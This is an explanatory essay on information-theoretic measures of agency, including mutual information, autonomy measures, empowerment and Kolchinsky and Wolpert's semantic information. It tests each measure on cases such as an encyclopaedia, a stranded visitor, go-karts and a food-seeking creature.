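# Measuring agency by information or by influence: the encyclopaedia, the stranded person and other test cases

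## What is being measured, and three ways to measure it

Agency is a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. People have it and stones do not, while bacteria, thermostats and companies are harder to classify. Many definitions give a yes-or-no answer, but a graded measure gives a number, so one thing can be more of an agent than another. Several researchers have tried to base such a measure on information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication. They disagree about whether to measure how much a thing knows about its surroundings, how much it could come to know about them, or how much it can change them.

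*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) starts from a well-known yes-or-no definition of agency that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed in 2009. Under this definition, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adjusts its behaviour according to them. A system that fails any of these conditions has no agency. We can use this checklist to tell a bird from a wall, but not to decide whether a crow has more agency than a beetle.

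Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, wanted an approach that applies to any physical system, "whether a rock, a hurricane, a bacterium, or a sample from an alien planet". They suggest that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information, meaning the part of its information about the world that it needs in order to keep existing. The first use of a graded measure is to compare things like these, which are too different for any single list of organs or behaviours to fit them all.

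A second use is to find agents that nobody has labelled. Suppose we had a complete record of a physical system, covering every particle at every moment, but didn't know which parts were organisms. We could divide the record into "system" and "environment" in many ways, compute the measure for each division, and keep the divisions that score highest. Kolchinsky and Wolpert sketch this search but leave it, along with the choice of which quantity to maximise, to future work. Baltieri (2023) surveys such definitions in *First-principles definitions of agents* and still lists the need to know beforehand where the agent is as a limitation of semantic information. The search would remove that limitation if it worked, but it would also inherit every fault of the measure, so it would return libraries if they scored highest.

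### Checking a measure against cases

There is no established measure of agency to check a new one against, so researchers test a proposed measure on cases where most people already agree. Biehl (2017), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, grounds a formal definition in the claim that humans are undeniably agents. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, likewise check that their definition counts humans as agents. It does, because people usually change their behaviour when they learn that their actions now have different consequences. Abel and Barreto's group contrast a wall with a bird. A wall that a wrecking ball knocks over has in some sense "done" something, but the source of the action lies in the ball and its operator, whereas a bird that flaps its wings is the source of its own movement.

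The thermostat is the most popular test case but probably the least useful, because people disagree too much about whether it is an agent for it to decide between two measures. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, think that most people would not want to call it a true agent. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating it as a borderline case, since "if it is cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions of it. For Kenton and colleagues, a thermostat on the wall is not an agent, but a thermostat together with the process that designed it is one, because the designers would have built it differently if the heater had worked differently. Kagan and colleagues put the classical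 on/off thermostat in the lowest of their three classes of information processing, but they put the "bang-bang" thermostat, which is also an on/off device, in the middle one.

Even where people agree, their agreement is only modest evidence, because it reflects how they use a word, and a good theory might reasonably depart from that usage in some cases. But a measure that gets the clearest cases backwards needs a very strong justification, and two thought experiments are clear enough to test the proposals in this way.

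An encyclopaedia holds a great deal of information about the world, but it does nothing, and few people would call it an agent to any degree.

A traveller stranded in an unfamiliar country knows almost nothing about it. They can still look around, choose and act, and nearly everyone would call them an agent.

### Entropy, mutual information, capacity and intervention

The candidate measures all draw on a small set of definitions, most of which go back to Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Shannon was working on telegraphs and telephones, and he set aside the meaning of messages as irrelevant to the engineering problem. The important fact was that the actual message is one of a set of possible messages. If there are N possible messages, all equally likely, picking one out takes log₂ N bits. A relay with two positions can store 1 bit, and each symbol from a 32-symbol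 teletype carries 5 bits.

**Entropy** extends this to possibilities that are not equally likely. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over all the values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit; a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47, because one can usually guess the result.

**Mutual information** is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

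I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after someone learns Y. An honest witness's report of a fair coin toss has 1 bit of mutual information with the result, while a guess by someone who slept through the toss has none.

Three properties of mutual information are important later. It is symmetric, I(X;Y) = I(Y;X), so a weather vane has as much information about the wind as the wind has about the vane, although only the wind pushes the vane. It measures dependence and not accuracy, so a vane mounted back to front scores as high as a correct one, because anyone who knows about the mistake can still work out the wind direction. It is also defined over a range of possible situations and their probabilities, so there is no mutual information in a single photograph of a vane and a flag.

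**Channel capacity** is the most information that a channel can carry from its input X to its output Y, if the sender may choose how often to use each input:

C = max I(X;Y), taken over all choices of p(x)

A panel with eight buttons wired to two different chimes has a capacity of 1 bit per press, because a listener can tell only the two chimes apart. Capacity measures how much information a channel could carry, so Shannon's teletype, which can send n symbols per second, has a capacity of 5n bits per second even when no one is typing.

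None of these quantities distinguishes a cause from a coincidence. A falling barometer and a coming storm have plenty of mutual information, and neither produces the other, since low air pressure is behind both. An **intervention** separates the two possibilities by setting a variable to a value from outside, so that later differences are due to it and not to a shared cause. The usual notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is do(x):

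P(storm | needle low) > P(storm), but P(storm | do(needle low)) = P(storm)

Seeing the needle drop is a reason to expect a storm. Pushing it down with a finger is not.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert use a gentler intervention. They destroy only the correlation between the system and its environment, leaving each with its usual probabilities. To do this, they replace the joint distribution p(x,y) with the product p(x)p(y), then let events continue and see whether the system fares worse. In practice, this means moving a thing into surroundings that its information does not fit, which is the swap test.

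### The three candidates

**Stored information** is the mutual information between a thing's present state and the state of its surroundings. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, an essay on a result in control theory, treats modelling the environment in order to bring something about as the core feature that makes agents special. If so, it is natural to ask how much of a model a thing has. The definition of stored information does not mention goals, beliefs or sense organs, and the information can sit in neurons, ink or silicon, so an observer could in principle compute it from the physics alone. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give the example of a simulated creature that looks for food in one of five places and starts out knowing which, so it stores log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits. They also show that their semantic information can never exceed the total stored, so a thing that stores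 nothing about its environment also scores zero on this kind of semantic information.

Mutual information cannot capture the words "for the purpose of" in that argument, which will cause problems. A similar problem affects a related proposal by Krakauer and colleagues. *Hybrid Life* (2022) summarises one version of it as saying that a system has more agency the more self-predictable it is, meaning the better its present state predicts its next one. But an undisturbed stone does this very well, since it will be in the same state a second from now. Baltieri lists "no action" among the limitations of the approach.

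**The capacity to acquire information** is how much a thing could come to know about its surroundings, or be changed by them, over a stated time. One reason to measure this instead of stored information is that a fixed store goes out of date. A bacterium swimming toward food has little use for a map of where nutrients were last week, so it takes measurements as it goes. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define this kind of information separately from stored information. Another reason, which Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) give in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, is that a machine whose inputs cannot influence its outputs probably lacks agency altogether. Their measure, plasticity, is how much a thing's observations influence its later actions, so it requires more than taking in information.

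**Influence** is how much the state of the world depends causally on what a thing does, and we test for it by changing what the thing does and seeing what else changes. It is closest to the ordinary meaning of agency, since nobody can steer an outcome without affecting it. Because the test requires an intervention, a barometer does not count as influencing the storm it predicts. The best-known version is empowerment, the largest amount of information that a thing's actions can carry to its own later observations. In an example from Abel, Bowling and colleagues, a car with a full tank has more empowerment than a car with an empty one because it can bring about more outcomes. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes another advantage of empowerment, which is that it measures the options open to a system rather than the reward it collects, so one can apply it without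 first deciding what the system's goals are.

The last two candidates both measure what a thing could do, and Kagan and colleagues give a reason to prefer that. The best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards without being a worse player. They also hold that a brain's capacity for agency does not shrink merely because the body cannot carry out the intended actions. If someone locks a person in a room, the number of things that person can change in the world falls, but the skill Kagan and colleagues have in mind stays the same. There is real disagreement about whether agency should fall too, and choosing a measure means taking a position on it.

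### The eight-valley example

An island has eight valleys, and only one has water. Each valley is equally likely to have it, so the uncertainty about its location is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, which three well-chosen yes-or-no questions would resolve. A guidebook gives the name of the right valley. A visitor without the guidebook has no idea which valley has water, but can walk to any of them and check.

Anyone scoring these cases must first make some choices that the formulas leave open. Kolchinsky and Wolpert list three: where the system stops and the environment begins, the length of time in question, and the initial probabilities. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* adds that the resolution must stay fixed when comparing influence across systems, because a finer description can reveal more outcomes. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues conclude from choices of this kind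 that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame. One of their examples, from the physicist Niels Bohr, is a stick that may count as part of the person holding it or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. A guidebook in a visitor's hand may likewise count as part of the visitor or part of the surroundings.

In this example the guidebook and the visitor are separate, the moment of measurement is the visitor's arrival, and the only fact at issue is which valley has the water. Other information doesn't count, such as a real visitor's knowledge that water runs downhill or the ferry times in a real guidebook.

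Mutual information is defined over a range of possible situations, so we can imagine eight equally likely versions of the island that differ only in which valley has water, each with its own correct edition of the guidebook. Reading the book reduces the uncertainty about the valley from 3 bits to 0, so the book stores 3 − 0 = 3 bits. The visitor arrives in the same state of mind on all eight islands. Even a perfect scan of the visitor's brain would leave the uncertainty at 3 bits, so the visitor starts with 3 − 3 = 0 bits of stored information.

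## An encyclopaedia: much information and no action

The guidebook stores 3 bits of information and the visitor stores none, so the guidebook scores higher on this measure, and a bigger book would score higher still. When facts are independent of one another, their bits add up. A gazetteer that correctly covers a thousand islands like this one stores 3,000 bits about water alone, and an encyclopaedia also has river lengths, melting points and the dates of battles. The score doesn't depend on anything the book does, so it would be the same if the book were locked in a safe or written in a language that nobody alive can read.

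A guidebook that is sometimes wrong can still hold most of the information that a perfect one would. Suppose the guidebook names the right valley nine times in ten and otherwise names one of the other seven at random. Its reader still has 0.75 bits of uncertainty, so the book stores 2.25 bits instead of 3.

A large enough library would hold more information than any person, yet nobody thinks that adding facts to a library makes it an agent. This answers the objection that the comparison is unfair to the visitor because it counts only a single fact. A real adult has decades of memories, which may well contain more information than any encyclopaedia. Most of those memories are about home rather than the island, but even if we count them all, they amount to a finite number of bits, which a library with enough accurate, independent facts will exceed.

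### Why a single snapshot is not enough

Suppose a careless printer puts "valley five" in every copy, whatever the island is like, and one copy happens to reach an island where the water really is in valley five. In a photograph, it looks just like a properly researched copy. The two differ only in what would have been on the page if the water had been somewhere else. An equivalent formula for mutual information brings this out:

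I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

With researched editions, only eight combinations of valley and text occur, each with probability 1/8. If text and valley were unrelated, each of these combinations would have probability 1/64. The ratio is 8, so an edition stores log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information about the valley. With the careless printer, the text is always the same, so each combination has the same probability as it would if text and valley were unrelated. The ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the lucky copy stores no information about the valley.

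The score also depends on how likely each possible island is. If valley five has the water on 93% of islands and each of the others on 1%, the initial uncertainty is only 0.56 bits, so a perfect guidebook with the same text stores 0.56 bits instead of 3.

### The computer and its casing

*Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (Flint, 2021) introduces a series of essays about what it means, in purely physical terms, for knowledge to accumulate in a region of space. Flint wants a definition that does not take "agent" or "computer" as a basic concept. It should work on a sealed shipping container full of animals, plants and machines, given only the physical state of everything inside and a region that somebody has pointed to. Flint's aim is to recognise things that could exert great power over the future, including AI systems that have learned more than their builders expected,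 and he suspects that nothing gets such power without knowledge.

Mutual information is a natural candidate for measuring agency. Suppose the container holds a computer with a camera and a program that looks for a certain object and records its location. We set up the container many times with the object in different locations, let the computer finish its search, and compare the computer's state with the object's location. If there are eight possible locations, the mutual information rises from 0 to 3 bits during the search.

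But the light that enters the camera also falls on everything else within sight of the object, including the computer's casing. Each photon may excite an electron or break a chemical bond there. Over time, these traces could also come to have high mutual information with the object's location. The casing would then have as much "knowledge" as the memory chips. Flint makes the same point about a rock in orbit, which picks up enormous amounts of information about human affairs from light reflected off the Earth.

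Self-knowledge causes a different problem. A computer that uses an electron microscope to draw a circuit diagram of its own processor is surely learning something. Yet the mutual information between anything and itself is

I(X;X) = H(X) − H(X|X) = H(X)

which is simply its entropy, and drawing the diagram doesn't raise it. By this standard a rock is already a perfect map of itself. A reader of the series suggested looking at the part of the computer that does the learning. If we compare the memory with the processor, and keep the two separate, the mutual information does rise as the diagram takes shape. A paper wiring diagram taped inside the lid would score just as well, though.

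Flint concludes that information is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, because mutual information does not measure whether anything can access and use the information. This conclusion is about knowledge, not agency, and an encyclopaedia is not a counterexample to it. In the comments, Flint credits a textbook on Newtonian mechanics with actionable knowledge, and wants there to be an objective difference between an ordinary rock and an alien artefact inscribed with deep facts about the universe. Flint also thinks that a ship that maps a coast has accumulated knowledge even if it sinks before anyone uses the map. A definition that met all these demands would still, rightly, give an encyclopaedia a high score.

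The casing example also applies to agency. If high mutual information can occur wherever light falls, it is poor evidence of knowledge and can hardly be better evidence of agency. The claim that mutual information is necessary for knowledge applies less well to agency, because the visitor is an agent despite having no information about where the water is.

### Replies on behalf of mutual information

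Several readers defended the measure against the example of the casing. Their replies are partly convincing, but an encyclopaedia is a harder case because its information is clear and easy to use.

The commenter duck_master argued that mutual information is basically the right definition of knowledge, as long as we say how finely we are describing the object. The orbiting rock does have knowledge of human affairs if we describe it atom by atom, but if we describe it as an ordinary lump, it has information only about its rough chemistry and largest fractures. Another reader likewise expected the casing's information to disappear as the measurements got coarser, while the computer's would remain. That seems right about the casing, but the encyclopaedia would keep its information too, because printed letters are visible to the naked eye. A description that recorded only the book's size and weight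 would make the eight editions look identical, so they would store 0 bits. But it would also leave out everything in the visitor's brain, because nerve cells are far smaller than printed letters.

duck_master later added that knowledge is actionable when its representation is simple enough for an agent to act on. Flint doubted that simplicity was the answer, since notches in a piece of wood that track the moon are simpler than a mechanics textbook and less useful. An encyclopaedia does well on either view. Its publishers want it to be easy to use.

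A different reply uses the one-time pad, a cipher that combines each bit of a message with a secret random bit. Let A be 0 or 1 depending on which end of the container the object is at, let B be background noise, and let the trace on the casing be C = A ⊕ B, which is 0 if A and B are equal and 1 if they differ. If B is a fair coin toss independent of A, C is equally likely to be 0 or 1 wherever the object is, so I(A;C) = 0. Only someone who already knew B could recover A from the trace. So the casing may seem informative only because we imagined knowing everything else about the container, and realistic uncertainty about the background would remove the information.

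This reply works if the noise hides the information as well as a real cipher would. If the noise flips each trace with a probability of only 0.4, a single trace still carries about 0.03 bits, and a thousand independent traces would reveal the object's position almost with certainty. The reply doesn't help with the encyclopaedia, because legible print has hardly any noise. A publisher could lower the score by printing the enciphered text in one volume and the key in another. Each volume alone would then store 0 bits about the water, although the two together would store 3.

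Chloe Thompson proposed dropping the range of possible worlds and using Kolmogorov complexity instead. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The knowledge that an object r contains about x would then be K(x) − K(x|r), which is how much shorter the program can be if it can read r. This measure applies to a single book on a single island. Accurate encyclopaedias still score highly, but so does the careless printer's lucky copy. Thompson saw that as an advantage, since we could examine an inscribed rock from space without knowing how the inscription got there, but soon had second thoughts. A short program can take a very long time to run, so the measure doesn't capture how usable the information is, and its average is close to ordinary mutual information anyway.

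The only reply that lowers the encyclopaedia's measured agency is that information counts only when it is accessible for some goal, meaning that it makes its holder better at reaching that goal. Changes that an unnoticed event leaves in a sleeper's cells would not count. If the goal is to find water, reading the guidebook raises the visitor's chance of picking the right valley first from 1/8 to 1. Correcting a misprint in a closed guidebook leaves the book's own chance of reaching the water at zero, so the book's accessible information is 0 bits.

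Flint liked the idea but pointed out that it requires a definition of a goal. The reader who proposed it had a generous notion of ability, under which a screw "knows how" to fit a threaded hole. If goals are defined as loosely, "contain a true sentence about the water" might be one, and correcting the misprint would be progress towards it. A stricter definition would rule this out, but mutual information was attractive partly because it didn't require defining goals at all. The reply also leaves the visitor with 0 bits on arrival, so at best the visitor ties with the encyclopaedia.

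### Counting only digital states

Flint's next attempt keeps mutual information but is stricter about which physical states count. A digital abstraction layer groups detailed physical states so that the present group is enough to predict the next one. Engineers design computer memory to have this property. Each cell can hold its electrons in countless arrangements, but we can sort these into "high" and "low" and predict what the machine will do next from the highs and lows alone. DNA has four such groups, one for each base, which gives 2 bits per position.

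Most groupings fail the test. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on or off at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are on. If we record only whether each row has an odd or even number of "on" cells, we can't predict which rows will be odd or even at the next step.

Under the new definition, knowledge is the mutual information between the digital states of a region and the detailed physical state of the whole system. The traces on the casing no longer count as knowledge because they are not digital states, and a rock no longer counts as a perfect map of itself.

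A printed book still qualifies. Suppose we group all the possible arrangements of ink on a page by the words they form. The ink may fade a little overnight, but a page that reads "valley five" today will read the same tomorrow, so the present group predicts the next one almost perfectly. The eight editions fall into eight different groups, so the guidebook still contains 3 bits of information. We could exclude it by requiring that the digital states change by themselves, as a running computer's do. But that could also exclude DNA, which stays much the same throughout an organism's life, and Flint wants the definition to cover what a genome holds about the environment its ancestors lived in.

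That requirement would not exclude a machine that records every image from a camera, which is Flint's own counterexample. Suppose a camera tours the island and its recording has 3 bits about the water and 1,000 bits about the positions of pebbles. A visitor makes the same tour and remembers only where the water is. The recorder has 1,003 bits to the visitor's 3. Thinking about what they saw can't help the visitor catch up, because no processing of data D into a model M can add information about the world X:

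I(X;M) ≤ I(X;D)

Turning observations into a model that someone can act on normally means discarding most of them, so the score usually falls just when we would say that knowledge has increased.

### Information about one's own future

All these measures concern information about the outside world. Another possibility is that an agent is special because of the information it has about itself, and in particular about what it will do next. Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, proposed two measures along these lines. Let S_n be the state of a system at step n and E_n the state of its environment. The simpler measure is

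A\* = I(S_{n+1}; S_n)

or how well the system's present state predicts its next one. It is meant for systems that have full control over their environment. For systems that can't influence their environment at all, the other measure first takes account of what the environment already predicts. With one step of history it is

A = I(S_{n+1}; S_n | E_n) = H(S_{n+1} | E_n) − H(S_{n+1} | S_n, E_n)

*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* explains the first term as the degree to which the environment does not determine the system. The second term is the uncertainty that remains once we also know the system's own state. A system therefore scores well when its next state follows from its own past but is not determined by its environment. A machine that tosses a fair coin at every step scores 1 − 1 = 0, because nothing determines its next state. A weather vane that follows the wind also scores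 zero (0 − 0), because the wind determines everything.

Both measures apply to a closed guidebook, at least by the conditions that Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, give for them. The water does not depend on the text, and once the book is in print, the text does not depend on the water. We can therefore calculate both, in bits, for three kinds of guidebook, using the same eight equally likely islands:

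| Guidebook | A\* | A | A\* − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Right nine times in ten | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Names a valley at random | 3 | 3 | 0 |

A\* is 3 bits in every row because today's text always determines tomorrow's. A is zero for the accurate book, but for the wrong reason. The location of the water already predicts what the book says, so the text adds no further information. Misprints raise A, and a book of pure guesses gets the maximum score.

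The quantity in the last column is called non-trivial informational closure. Ingel and colleagues read a positive value as a sign of how much an agent models the regularities of its environment. In *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) expect high values for communities of organisms. A closed, accurate reference book has the highest possible value here.

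These numbers reflect the same stable-object objection as the undisturbed stone. *ACI 6: A Non-Dualistic ACI Model* defines autonomy as the mutual information between an object's present and future states, and the objection also came up in the comments on that essay. Akira Pyinya, who wrote it, replied that a rock may be stable in size and shape while its position depends heavily on natural forces and people, and that the definition of agency is more complex than this. The reply helps with a pebble on a beach, but much less with a boulder or a book that stays on its shelf, because their positions are stable too.

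The objection is more serious for things that change slowly than for things that never change. A\* can never exceed the entropy of the system's states, so an object that is always in the same state scores 0. Ingel and colleagues calculate the measures from the share of time that a system spends in each state over the long run, so a single guidebook that never changes has an A\* of 0 bits. It gets 3 bits only if we start with eight equally likely editions.

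A boulder that floods occasionally shift has a 99% chance of staying in its valley on any given day, and otherwise is equally likely to end up in any of the other seven. Its A\* is 2.89 bits per day. A visitor who is exploring stays put on half the days and otherwise walks to one of the other seven valleys at random, which gives 0.60 bits per day. Krakauer and colleagues warn that the choice of time scale is critical, but a longer one doesn't give the visitor a higher score than the boulder, because over a thousand days both scores are practically zero.

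Intervening on the system doesn't fix this. *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2018) argues that correlations over time can't separate what the system contributes from what the environment contributes, and suggests disturbing the system to see what happens. Bertschinger and colleagues had already defined a causal version of their measure for cases where the system and environment influence each other. But if we paste a different valley's name over the one in the guidebook, tomorrow's page will show the new name, because the book's present state causes its next state. Eight different settings today lead to eight different pages tomorrow, so a causal version of A\* again gives 3 bits for both the accurate book and the random one.

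Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, tested the measures on simulated agents that had evolved to follow a winding path. Each had a tiny network with at most four internal units. Among the 97 agents that completed every path, A\* had a correlation of 0.99 with plain entropy, so it measured little more than how varied an agent's internal states were. The other measure, calculated with the last four sensor readings, was close to zero when the symbols for "left" and "right" had fixed meanings and about 1 bit when their meanings changed from trial to trial. Albantakis thinks that, in the version with two turn symbols, this bit was probably the agent's memory of which symbol meant which. Bertschinger (2009), in a research summary also titled *Autonomy*, reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory too. This makes it harder to use such measures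 to rule out the encyclopaedia, which is almost entirely memory.

A single cell in the Game of Life shows that self-determination can amount to staying the same. With three neighbours on, the cell will be on at the next step whatever its present state. With two, it keeps its present state, and with any other number it will be off. Its own state therefore makes a difference in only 28 of the 256 possible neighbourhoods. If all 256 are equally likely and the cell is on half the time, then A = 28/256, or about 0.11 bits, all from cases where the cell stays as it was. *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* (2025), which works through this example with related measures, concludes that self-determination is necessary for agency but not sufficient.

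*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view, proposing that the same conditions that make a system unpredictable to outside observers also allow it to be autonomous. A closed book would correctly get a low score by that standard. A turbulent river would get a high score if unpredictability were the only test, but the paper adds other conditions, including limits on how completely a system can represent its environment.

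Krakauer and colleagues use A\* and A to search for individuals in data, by adding variables to a candidate system as long as its autonomy increases. They prove that neither measure can fall when the system grows. Every unrelated booklet of random guesses would add another 3 bits, so a search that began with the visitor would end up including the whole shelf. They recognise that a further requirement is needed to separate living things from merely physical ones, and suggest a capacity for self-preservation, with mechanisms that monitor a system's internal state and correct deviations. This would exclude the encyclopaedia, which cannot mend a torn page the way a person's body heals a cut finger. But neither formula includes this requirement, and a record of a book that had never been damaged would not show whether the book could repair itself.

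## A go-kart and a bird moved to new surroundings

Every measure so far has counted information in the guidebook that does nothing for the guidebook itself. The swap test moves a thing to surroundings that do not match its information, and counts only the information that makes a difference. A walker who has memorised the guidebook to a different island will set off for the wrong valley, while a guidebook on the wrong island lies on its shelf as before.

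### Three go-karts

Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, arrived at the test by considering a computer that tracks a satellite. The computer listens for the satellite's radio signals and has only enough power to send one message back. Before it receives any signals, its chance of success is about the same wherever the satellite is. As signals come in, it settles on one position, and is then likely to succeed only if the satellite is there. Learning has made its success more sensitive to the state of the world, although we usually think of knowledge as making someone more flexible. Flint suggests measuring knowledge by this sensitivity.

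The main test case involves three computer-driven go-karts approaching a right turn. The first uses a camera to estimate the shape of the turn and plans its path to match. The second drives straight until it bumps into a wall, corrects its direction a little and carries on. The third drives exactly like the second, but also saves data from various sensors to a hard drive.

Just as each go-kart enters the turn, we freeze the world, replace the right turn with a left one, and let time run again. The modelling go-kart has already begun to steer right. It needs a few observations to detect the change, and by then it is badly placed, so it takes the left turn worse than if that turn had been there from the start. The bumping go-kart drives straight until it hits the wall and then corrects itself, as it would have done on either turn. The recording go-kart does the same. Its hard drive contains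 detailed data about the right turn, but its steering never uses the drive, so the swap doesn't make its driving any worse.

Flint gives no lap times, but invented ones can illustrate the scoring. Left and right turns are equally likely, so the direction of the turn carries 1 bit of information.

| Go-kart | Stored information at the entrance | Time after an ordinary approach | Time after a swap | Loss |
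|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models the turn | 1 bit | 10 s | 14 s | 4 s |
| Bumps and corrects | 0 bits | 16 s | 16 s | 0 s |
| Bumps and records | 1 bit, plus everything else on the drive | 16 s | 16 s | 0 s |

The modelling go-kart is still the fastest after the swap. But the test compares each go-kart only with itself, and the swap doesn't slow down a machine that ignores the shape of the track, even if that machine was slow to begin with. To turn this into a measure, Flint would repeat the swap for many similar environments and average how much worse the go-kart does than if it had been in each one from the start.

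The bumping go-kart gets round the track without remembering anything about the turn, but only slowly. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove that good performance sometimes requires memory. If two environments look the same at some point but require incompatible actions there, any policy that comes close to the best possible result in both must have different memory contents in each, because its current observations are the same in both. If fog hid the bend and the only clue was a sign further back, a go-kart would have to remember the sign to take both left and right turns at full speed, and scrambling that memory would slow it down.

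### The ship that sinks with its map

Flint's own counterexample to the swap test is the ship that sinks before anyone uses its map of the coast. Nobody's actions depended on the map, so by that test there was no knowledge aboard, even though a visitor could have watched an accurate map taking shape.

One reader commented on *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* that the example confuses the information a region holds with the information a given agent can get out of it. The sunken map holds plenty of information, and so does the recording go-kart's hard drive, since we could retrieve it and find accurate measurements. We should therefore count both or neither, depending on whether we are counting the information held or the information the ship or go-kart used. The reader did see a difference in how much computation it takes to get from each record to a decision. A navigator can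 steer by a map almost at once, but someone would have to work out the shape of the track from the raw sensor data.

Another comment sketches a test for accessibility. A helmsman uses the information in a map if changing the map would change the steering, and if a helmsman who ignored the map would reach the intended village from far fewer starting conditions. The information is accessible if a small change, such as carrying the map aboard, would lead the helmsman to use it this way. One problem case is a helmsman on the other side of the world, who could read the map but has no reason to.

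The distinction helps more with agency than with knowledge. An encyclopaedia's information is accessible to its readers, but it would be a reason to call the encyclopaedia an agent only if it were accessible to the encyclopaedia itself.

### Measuring survival instead of lap times

Flint's test needs a task, and somebody has to choose it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert avoid assigning a system a goal by looking at whether it keeps existing. A **viability function** gives its degree of existence as a number. Theirs is the negative of the entropy of the system's state X after a time τ:

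V = −H(X_τ)

The reasoning is that there are far more ways to be dead than alive. One estimate they cite is that the possible arrangements of a bacterium's atoms outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2 to the power of 46 million. If we are very uncertain which state a system is in, it is therefore unlikely to be in one of the few that allow it to maintain itself. For a system with N possible states, K of them viable, they derive an approximate upper limit:

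P(viable) ≲ (log₂ N − H) / (log₂ N − log₂ K)

With N = 2¹⁰⁰, K = 2²⁰ and an entropy of 60 bits, the chance of being viable is at most about 40/80, or one half. But low entropy doesn't guarantee survival, because a system could reliably be in a single dead state. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also point out that a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy, so the function would not show a change from one to the other. They allow other functions, including the probability that the system is in a viable state, when a researcher can say which states are viable.

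The **value of information** is the difference between viability with the correlation intact and viability after scrambling:

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

A visitor who has memorised the right guidebook has time to reach only one valley before dying of thirst. Scrambling pairs each visitor with a random island, so one visitor in eight still has the right valley in mind. If viability is the probability of survival, the information is worth 1 − 1/8 = 0.875.

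Scrambling everything shows whether the information matters, but it does not show which part. For that, Kolchinsky and Wolpert use partial scrambling. A function φ groups the states of the environment Y, and the system keeps its information about the groups but loses any information about differences within them. The commenter johnswentworth suggested a similar picture to Flint. A smith who cannot distinguish two kinds of iron has to treat both in the same way, so we can think of missing information as a constraint on action. The amount of semantic information is the least that the system can keep without any change in viability:

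S = min I(X; φ(Y)), over all φ that leave V unchanged

Suppose a creature knows which of two places has food, and also has 1,000 bits about its surroundings that never affect its survival. Only 1 of the 1,001 bits it stores is semantic.

### A rock, a hurricane and a bird

Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate the value of information with three informal cases. If we swap rocks between fields and wait a year, they are no more likely to have crumbled to dust than rocks we left alone, so their information about their surroundings has practically no value.

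A hurricane is a better test because it depends on a constant flow of energy from warm sea to cold air. But the value is low again, because hurricanes we move around the summertime Caribbean are in much the same condition an hour later as hurricanes we don't move. *The Physics of Life* (Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues, 2025) likewise suggests that some non-living systems, such as hurricanes, may sustain themselves without semantic information.

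The bird has hidden food around a forest and remembers where. If we move it to a random forest, it cannot find its stores and is more likely to die within the year, so the value of its information is high.

The hurricane's low score depends on moving it only to places with warm water and cool air. If we also allowed dry land, many of the relocated hurricanes would soon die out, and the fact that hurricanes form over warm sea would look like valuable information. The same problem would arise for a rock if some of the fields it could be moved to were volcanoes. Flint's condition that the new environments be similar to the original has the same purpose, but neither version of the test defines how similar they have to be.

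### Food in one of five places

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's simulated creature starts in the middle of a row and knows which of five equally likely locations has food. It moves towards the food and eats as soon as it is within one location of it.

The creature needs only some of its 2.32 bits. It can reach food in location 2, 3 or 4 without moving, so it needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Those possibilities have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, so their entropy is 1.37 bits. That is the amount of semantic information, about 60% of the total.

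Its value is 22.1 bits of viability after five time steps. Counting the cases roughly explains this figure. After full scrambling, there are 25 equally likely combinations of where the food is and where the creature expects it. In 6 of them, the food is at one end and the creature starves because it stays in the middle or walks the other way. Death has an entropy of 100 bits in the model, and 6/25 of 100 is 24, close to the reported value. The result therefore depends on the modellers' choice of entropy for death as well as on the creature's behaviour.

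Dividing the value by the information stored gives 22.1/2.32, or about 9.5. This ratio compares the benefit of information with the minimum energy needed to get it. For real food, the ratio can be enormous. Learning which of two places has a hamburger takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. If the hamburger contains a million joules and there is time to check only one place, that bit of information adds half a million joules, on average, to the energy obtained.

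A variant of the creature has the same knowledge but moves away from the food. It also has 1.37 bits of semantic information, because the same distinctions affect its survival, but the value of that information is −13.7 bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert, who tie agency to semantic information, leave open whether its amount, its value or some other measure should count. If the amount counts, the two creatures are agents to the same degree, but if the value counts, the one that moves away from food ranks below a rock.

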